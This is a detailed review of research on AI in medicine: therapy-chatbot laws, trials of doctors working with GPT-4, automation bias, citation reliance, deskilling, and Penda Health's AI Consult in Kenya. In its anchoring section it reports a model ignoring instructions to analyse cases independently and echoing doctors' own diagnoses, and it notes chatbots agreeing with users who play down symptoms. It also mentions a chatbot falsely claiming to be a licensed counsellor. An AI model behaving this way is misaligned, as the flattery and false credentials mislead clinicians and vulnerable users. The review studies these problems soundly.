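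California considered a bill that would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and regulated AI in formal health care (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*). There was no federal statute as of October 2026, but eleven states require companion chatbot providers to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to tell users that they are talking to AI. These laws may reach more distressed people than the therapy bans do.

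### For and against a ban

The best argument for a ban is that no one is accountable for a chatbot's care as a therapist is for their own. IFLScience's *AI chatbots found to violate ethical standards* quotes Iftikhar as saying that human therapists have governing boards and can be liable for malpractice, while no established framework covers chatbots that commit the same breaches. A chatbot on the platform Character.AI that claimed to be a licensed counsellor had taken part in more than 40 million conversations. A small notice on the page told users to treat everything it said as fiction.

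Clients are also poorly equipped to protect themselves. One peer counsellor in Iftikhar's study said she knew enough to steer the model back when it made mistakes. Someone who has never had therapy would not know enough to do this, and may like the most harmful replies.

Supporters of the Illinois law had motives besides safety. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the law would protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. In a press release from the regulator, IDFPR (2025), the state's association of social workers welcomed the law as a win for "professional integrity". Therapists are not neutral about whether anyone else should do their work, though the safety argument may still be right.

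Opponents can point to the people who get no therapy. Moore and colleagues report that only 48 per cent of Americans who need mental health care receive it, and Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Someone on a three-month waiting list is choosing between a chatbot and nothing, so the Therabot trial's comparison with a waiting-list group is the relevant one.

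Moore and colleagues reply that need does not justify a treatment that makes dangerous mistakes, and recommend using AI to train therapists or to help people find one. Their objection is strongest for people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, whom the Therabot trial excluded, and weaker for people with mild anxiety who would otherwise have no help.

A ban on therapy chatbots also leaves people free to confide in general ones. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of US adults with diagnosed mental health conditions who used language models. Almost half had used the models for mental health support. More than half of those found them helpful, and 9 per cent had encountered replies that were incorrect, dismissive or otherwise bad. If Illinois removes a specialized app with a tested crisis procedure, some of the app's users will probably turn to ChatGPT. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, using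 ChatGPT instead of a specialized app made little difference to depression scores, but the trial was too small and its participants too healthy to reveal a difference in rare emergencies.

The researchers' views differ less than the laws do. Heinz and Moore both oppose letting a generative chatbot treat people by itself. The evidence supports barring companies from selling such a chatbot as a therapist, but gives much less support to barring licensed therapists from using one under close supervision. The Therabot trial is the best evidence for supervised use. A clinic that adopted it would have to pay staff to read the conversations and respond at night, when users often wrote, which would reduce the savings that make chatbots attractive where therapists are scarce.

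## Doctors given an AI opinion first, second or with citations

Trials so far give only partial support to the idea that an AI system's mistakes do less damage when a doctor can reject its advice than when a therapy chatbot works unsupervised. There is also little evidence from trials that a doctor with good AI advice does better than either the doctor or the AI alone.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

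Doctors had a median score of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The estimated difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8) is compatible with a modest benefit or a small loss. GPT-4 working alone had a median of 92 per cent. However, 12 of the 19 points for each case were for evidence for and against the three diagnoses, so the higher score does not mean that GPT-4 found the right diagnosis far more often than the doctors did. A doctor who has recognized the disease may not bother to argue against the other two, whereas a language model easily produces such lists.

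Still, the doctors had access to the same model and gained little from it. All 22 whose transcripts survived had used it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, since the researchers had carefully refined their own prompt for testing GPT-4 alone. More than half of the doctors used language models less than once a month or had never used one. Members of the public in the study by Bean and colleagues similarly left out details that the chatbot needed.

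GPT-4 was more useful when doctors had to decide what to do for a patient. The same group's next trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors five such cases. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports that access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent meta-analyses in which doctors with a language model did better on average than doctors without one, but the results varied widely and many of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

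### A system that compares two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to get more from the same kind of model by giving it a more definite role. They used GPT-4 with a long prompt and no extra training. The doctor pastes in the whole case, and the system produces its own ranked diagnoses and next steps. It then compares them with the doctor's in a table, showing where the two agree and criticizing each diagnosis. The doctor can argue with it before giving a final answer.

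The researchers randomly assigned 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, to two groups. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group read the system's opinion before forming their own. The 43 in the AI-second group answered with ordinary resources, pasted their answers and the case into the system, and then kept or revised their answers. The cases and scoring were the same as in the 2024 trial.

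| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90 per cent for AI alone, which is the median (89.5) rounded up. The mean, 87 per cent, should be compared with the other averages. The trial found no significant difference between AI alone and doctors who used it, so it gives no evidence that doctors using AI did better than AI alone.

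The 75 per cent comes from the AI-second group's first answers, because no group worked without AI throughout. Some of that group's improvement might therefore come from looking at the case again. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group (interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the 2024 result to the collaborative design, because the model alone performed about equally well in both trials. That seems plausible, and pasting in the whole case probably helped by itself. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to the new system or to ordinary ChatGPT. The doctors in Everett's trial also used generative AI more often, with 67 per cent using it more than once a month, compared with 42 per cent in Goh's.

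The most important part of the score for a patient is the 4 points for the final diagnosis and next steps. In the AI-second group, this part rose by about 15 percentage points after the doctors saw the system's opinion. It went up in 52 of 146 cases and down in 12 (8 per cent). Eleven of those 12 fell by a single point, which might mean the doctor replaced the best diagnosis with a merely plausible one. The scores do not show whether any of these changes would have hurt a patient.

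The AI-first group did 8.9 points better than the AI-second group on these decisions (interval 1.1 to 16). This is the trial's best evidence for showing the AI's opinion first. However, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval indicates, because the test apparently treated each case as independent even though each doctor contributed about four.

### Anchoring in both directions

AMIE's supervisors in Boston worried about anchoring, which is being swayed by the first opinion one sees. A doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" at the top of a list may look for signs of it and give less thought to diagnoses not listed. Everett and colleagues suspect that this happened in the AI-first group and cite earlier research in which it affected radiologists. Their trial could not measure anchoring because doctors in that group never recorded an opinion before seeing the system's. Anchoring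 on advice that is usually right would also raise scores, so the group's better decisions don't rule out a good deal of anchoring.

When the AI gives its opinion second, the doctor forms a first opinion without its influence, but the AI sees that opinion before giving its own. The prompt told the AI to complete its own analysis of the case before considering the doctor's answers. The researcher who ran and watched the sessions noticed that it did not seem to do so.

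To check, the team took 29 cases from each group, all from the same two vignettes, and compared the system's supposedly independent list with the diagnoses of doctors in the AI-second group. The list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the system had received the doctor's answers, and in 3 per cent when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

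The sample is small, and the researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, but a gap of 14 cases to 1 is hard to attribute to chance. A simple explanation is that a language model writes its reply from everything in the conversation so far, which still includes the doctor's answers even when the model is told to disregard them. Models also tend to agree with users, as the patient-facing chatbots did when someone played down a symptom.

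An AI that repeats a doctor's own suggestions can mislead the doctor even when every diagnosis on the list is reasonable. Two doctors who suspect the same disease have more reason for confidence if they reached that view independently than if one had read the other's notes. Nearly all the doctors in Everett's trial said the system's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, but in the AI-second group, part of that confidence rested on the system repeating their own suggestions.

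The order also changed how doctors talked to the system. Those in the AI-second group thanked it more often and made remarks such as "Yes, that is a great thought". They seem to have treated it a little more like a colleague, although a third of them never wrote anything beyond the required input.

A developer could keep the model from copying the doctor's opinion by sending it only the case, storing its answer and showing that answer after the doctor has committed to one. The model can answer this way, as it did in Everett's AI-first group, where it had no doctor's opinion to copy. The trial did not test having both the model and the doctor answer before seeing the other's opinion.

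### When the advice is wrong

Good average scores can hide over-reliance, because a doctor who follows every suggestion from a mostly accurate system will do well until the system makes a mistake. Researchers have therefore knowingly given doctors wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent overall, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who got the original recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

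Bad advice clearly still influenced the doctors after they took the course. But the trial had no control group without access to AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice in three cases rather than from following bad advice. It also had no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, did measure what clinicians do without AI. They asked 259 US hospital clinicians to treat patients who were dangerously short of breath. An AI model used X-rays and test results to estimate the likelihood of each of three causes. Every clinician first handled three cases alone. Some then saw all of the model's predictions. For others, the researchers withheld the wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the decisions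 for which the model's prediction was wrong, plus a few for which it was correct but the researchers withheld it for realism.

| | Right decision | Missed a needed treatment | Gave an unneeded treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians perform worse than they had alone. Withholding those predictions prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones, even though the clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a missing prediction did not mean the patient was healthy. Perhaps the conditions the model did mention seemed more likely as a result. Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that people can learn to interpret a missing prediction correctly.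 However, the experienced users also differed in other ways and were more often physicians.

The test also favored withholding, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez's critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Few hospitals would keep a product that was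 wrong so often, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary practice.

Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage whether doctors believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of knowing when to trust a consultant.

### Warnings and explanations

Telling doctors which advice to doubt can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three other language models.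 That group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

People had planted the errors in otherwise good advice, and other models may find such errors easy to spot. If several models have learned the same mistake from similar training data, the light could be green even though the advice is wrong.

The form of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 real cases with help from a language model. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the experiment, reports that step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of alternative diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Readers can check each step of the reasoning, whereas a list may only make the system look thorough. Everett's system relied heavily on lists, but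 it also gave the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Many medical AI products cite sources so that doctors can check the AI's answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors use such sources. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then answers from the passages it finds. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

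Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Across 736 decisions, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures that count only the decisions in which following or ignoring the AI would make a difference. *Relative AI reliance* is how often doctors whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's answer when it was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often doctors whose first answer was right kept it when the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100 per cent. A doctor who always followed the AI would score 100 per cent on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and a doctor who always ignored it would score the reverse.

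| Doctor's view of the citations | Doctor wrong, AI right: adopted the right answer | Doctor right, AI wrong: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

In the bottom row, doctors accepted about two thirds of the good advice and resisted about two thirds of the bad. The rows above it show how much this depended on the citations. When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage might cover the right disease and drug but lack the fact that settles the question.

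The citations may not have caused these reversals. The researchers did not randomize support, which was each doctor's own judgement after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor whose correct first answer was a guess might have been ready to change it anyway, and so read the passage generously. Wrong answers with plausible support may also come from harder questions. With only 23 decisions, the 95 per cent interval for the 34.8 per cent runs from 17 to 53 per cent. Without a group that saw CORA's answers but no citations, the study cannot show whether citations do more good than harm.

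In the same counts, when the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, it was usually CORA. CORA was right in 121 of 144 such disagreements when a citation seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 when none did, yet doctors adopted only 17 of those 50 answers. If doctors had copied CORA every time, they would have scored 87.5 per cent, about 5 points more than they did. In the 44 decisions where both the doctor's first answer and CORA's were wrong, no doctor ended up with the right one.

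This does not show that dermatologists should defer to CORA. The exam questions stated all the relevant facts, and the researchers used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough material, fewer than half of the original set. In practice, patients leave things out, and a doctor can look at the rash. But as models improve, accuracy alone will become a weaker reason to give doctors the final say. The better reason is that someone has to be able to catch the remaining errors and take responsibility for them, which requires doctors who can still make the diagnosis themselves.

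### Whether doctors lose skill

The clearest warning about skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In one randomized trial that Sánchez describes, it raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

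Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. Nineteen doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The Hospitalist reports that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

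The comparison was not randomized. Once AI was available, the patients still examined without it may have differed from those examined before, and detection might have changed with the season or for local reasons. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other factors, and the decline remained, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). They were surprised that the decline was larger in centres with higher starting rates. Chance alone would tend to produce that pattern, since an unusually high detection rate in one three-month period is likely to be followed by a more ordinary rate in the next.

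A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
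| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

When the results were adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The less experienced doctors had benefited from the software while they had it, but did not clearly stay better afterwards.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and reflect reduced attention in doctors used to being prompted, more than a loss of ability. They also excluded growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which are easy to miss, so they could have overlooked a decline in finding those.

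Spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from working out why a patient is breathless, and Sánchez's search found no direct evidence on whether using a language model weakens diagnosis. The mathematics trial in Turkey gives some reason to worry that medical students and junior doctors could leave the reasoning to the AI before they have learned to do it themselves. Having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's would at least keep them practising, although nobody seems to have tested whether this preserves skill.

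### Choosing the assistant's role

Hospitals have fairly good reason to prefer a fixed procedure, in which the model receives the whole case and has to comment on specific diagnoses, over simply giving doctors a chatbot. It is less clear whether the AI or the doctor should answer first. Scores in Everett's trial slightly favour showing the AI's opinion first, while the experiments with wrong advice favour having the doctor answer first, because a recorded answer gives the doctor something to defend and lets the hospital see what the AI changed. Sánchez proposes that hospitals consider monitoring how often clinicians override AI and how well they do without it, but overrides are hard to count when the AI's opinion comes first.

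Whether doctors see the AI's opinion first or second probably matters most when the AI is wrong, and Everett's trial did not test those cases separately. A direct test would give doctors the same mixture of right and wrong advice, randomize whether they saw it before or after answering, and keep their answers out of the model's input. It could also randomize whether the citations proved the answer, only matched its topic or were absent, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

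Most of this evidence comes from written cases, in which someone has already condensed a real patient's history, examination and tests. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested conditions closer to practice, with doctors receiving suggestions while they were still questioning the patient, but the consultations were simulated. In Boston, doctors received AMIE's list of diagnoses before seeing real patients. This was an AI-first design, but it had no control group.

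The strongest evidence from real care concerns a much narrower role, helping to read mammograms. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women that Sánchez describes, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, and no more cancers appeared between screening rounds than with standard reading. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the work of making one, and a busy doctor may not have time to do that for every patient. One alternative is an assistant that interrupts only when it detects a possible error, as AI Consult does in Kenyan clinics.

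## An AI error check in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult checks a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and interrupts only when it detects a possible serious error. Penda Health, a private provider with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers, who diagnose and treat most of its patients. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship, and often have no senior colleague to consult.

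The first version, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months, but some clinicians skipped it when a case seemed familiar. People also make mistakes in familiar cases, and this version could not catch those mistakes if the clinician suspected nothing and did not press the button.

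The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on. The prompt includes a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of each alert level. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average within three seconds.

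- **Green** appears as a tick and means that the model found no problem.
- **Yellow** appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** appears as a pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician may then leave everything as it was.

Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

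### A child with anaemia

Korom and colleagues describe a visit in which a mother brought in a two-and-a-half-year-old child who had vomited four times. The clinician examined the child and ordered a blood count and a rapid test for streptococcus, a common cause of bacterial throat infection. The streptococcus test was negative. The blood count showed a haemoglobin level of 9.9 grams per decilitre and unusually small red blood cells, which together indicate anaemia. The clinician entered "Tonsillitis, acute bacterial" as the only diagnosis.

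AI Consult then showed a red alert because the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia. It recommended looking for a cause such as iron deficiency, considering further tests, and including anaemia in the treatment plan. The clinician added vomiting and iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

The alert flagged something that is easy to overlook when a child comes in for vomiting. But it did not flag the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, which the negative test had made less likely. The final notes contain no iron test, so the clinician seems to have followed only part of the advice.

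### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared these clinicians' visits with those of the other half. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows the results from March onwards.

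| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. AI Consult prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that raters found treatment errors in about 49 per cent of visits with it, compared with about 57 per cent without it. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether the treatment contained an error.

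The raters also saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. A doctor may rate the same treatment more highly when the notes explain it better, so part of the improvement could be in record-keeping.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. It paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. It also advised on developing the tool, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). All but one of the study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and raters who did not know which group they were rating reduce the risk of bias, but researchers with less at stake still need to confirm the result.

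### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the comparison group, recording alerts that those clinicians never saw. It could then calculate the share of visits in each group in which the last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. The alerts changed little at first, when this share was between 35 and 40 per cent in both groups.

Some clinicians ignored the alerts because they did not realize how serious a red one was. Others may not have seen them in time, because the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Penda fixed the software and, in March, began coaching clinicians. A respected colleague at each clinic explained how to use AI Consult, and managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Each clinician also received a personal figure for unresolved red alerts and a ranking against colleagues. Some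 had to change how they worked, because they had been writing up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 per cent in the comparison group. Treatment errors were 4 per cent lower with AI Consult in the first month (interval −3 to 11) and 13 per cent lower afterwards. Coaching probably explains much of this change, but Penda did not randomize the coaching and improved the software at around the same time. The intervals for the two periods also overlap.

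Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits that started with a red alert also fell over time, from 45 to 35 per cent. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill that some researchers fear. It could also mean that clinicians had learned to write notes in a way that avoided red alerts.

### A trial of what happened to patients

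*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) tested whether patients did any better. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers who did not know the group assignments phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event.

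Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). The unadjusted odds ratio is (102/4,591) ÷ (94/4,560), or about 1.08, so the odds of failure were slightly higher with AI Consult. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds were lower with AI Consult, with a ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The reversal probably occurred because the two groups' patients came from different mixtures of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 per cent of patients in the AI group and 9 per cent in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2 per cent and 13 per cent. If treatment failed more often at clinics that supplied a larger share of the AI group than of the other group, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it was. In the invented example below, AI reduces failures by a quarter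 at each of two clinics.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 36 of 1,200 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 6 of 800 (0.75%) | 16 of 1,600 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 42 of 2,000 (2.1%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment largely removes the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. A single clinical officer with many failures may also have contributed to the reversal, and adjustment reduces that influence as well. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or report failure rates for each clinic, so neither explanation is certain.

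The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but its interval includes 1. The researchers estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a "23% decrease" that was not statistically significant. That decrease is in the adjusted odds of failure, but the raw number of failures was slightly higher with AI.

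Without AI, the failure rate was 2.0 per cent, which matched the 2 per cent that Agweyu and colleagues had planned for, although they say that failures were rarer than they had anticipated. The greater problem was that they designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a lot to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

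### Why better plans may not change two-week outcomes

The notes did improve in the trial. Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Several things could keep this improvement from affecting treatment failure.

Most of the patients had infections, and many infections clear up within two weeks whether or not the treatment was right. Some mistakes also take longer than that to cause harm. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, he would have gone home, and he might well have counted as a success two weeks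 later. An unnecessary antibiotic can also contribute to drug resistance without making the patient worse.

Patients' reports may even make poor prescribing look better than good prescribing. In the 2025 study, 7.9 per cent of patients whose medicines the raters considered inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. Perhaps some patients were satisfied because they got the medicine they expected.

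A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. Clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so reviewers may sometimes have been rating the model's writing. When Agweyu and colleagues examined particular decisions, they found no clear improvement in antibiotic use for fever, the diagnosis of high blood pressure or the detection of malnutrition in children. Clinicians with AI Consult gave proper antibiotic treatment, or rightly gave none, to 61 of 145 patients with fever (42 per cent), compared with 79 of 170 (46 per cent) for clinicians without it. These comparisons are too small to rule out a benefit, but they are a reason not to treat the better ratings as proof that care improved.

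Antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, while the model cost 4 cents. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### A thousand red alerts

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92 per cent in total. They rated it neutral in 40 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The table shows what clinicians did with the advice and how often the reviewers considered that response justified.

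| Clinician's response | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| All responses | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

Of the 716 responses that reviewers considered unjustified, 487 came from clinicians who had followed part of the advice. The low overall figure therefore does not mean that clinicians dismissed nearly three quarters of the warnings. A single alert can recommend stopping a medicine, ordering a test and explaining danger signs to a parent. A clinician who did only the most important of these would have followed part of the advice, and the published figures do not show which parts clinicians left out. The reviewers also relied on written records, so they could not consider good reasons that nobody had recorded.

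The 2025 study provides some evidence on which errors AI Consult missed, which a review of red alerts cannot show. Raters found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54 per cent where it was yellow and 34 per cent where it was green. The colours were therefore informative, but a green tick was weak reassurance and could lead clinicians to rely too much on the tool.

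### Why clinicians set sound advice aside

Obong'o and colleagues spoke to 42 staff at eight Penda clinics, most of them clinical officers. Staff generally valued the AI's advice but said it sometimes recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya or tests their clinic did not usually do. The AI could also depart from national guidelines on rehydration or diabetes, and it once classified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Slow internet connections delayed its replies.

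These interviews were about the version with a button, so they are better evidence of why clinicians did not ask for advice than of why they later overrode a pop-up. But clinicians made similar complaints in the 2025 survey about the second version, which 36 of the 57 clinicians with AI Consult answered. One reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything up.

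Advice that didn't suit the clinic could explain some of the partial responses, since a clinician can cancel a medicine immediately but can't order a test the clinic doesn't offer. It probably doesn't explain most of them, because the Kenyan doctors who reviewed the advice thought nearly all of it was appropriate. Lack of time may matter more. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, and that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are rarely wrong.

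Clinicians may also tend to keep their original plan. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits that used the first version and found that clinicians made no change in response to the advice in 62 per cent of them. They acted on 22 per cent of beneficial advice. Of the 115 pieces of harmful advice, 67 (58 per cent) appeared at least partly in the final notes.

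The difference between 22 and 58 per cent may largely reflect inertia rather than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found that in most of them the AI had failed to correct something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. Following such advice required no action, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan.

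### The clinician's authority and the unheeded warning

AI Consult leaves every decision to the clinician. This fits the preference for human authority that Reinecke and colleagues found in their survey, and it lets someone who has examined the patient overrule a model that has only the notes. It also means that a correct warning may have no effect. In the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they were not yet reliably visible.

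Penda could require clinicians to follow red alerts. This might improve care on average, since 918 of the alerts reviewed in the trial gave sound advice and 42 gave unsafe or inappropriate advice. But clinicians could no longer reject the bad advice, and they would be responsible for decisions they were not free to make.

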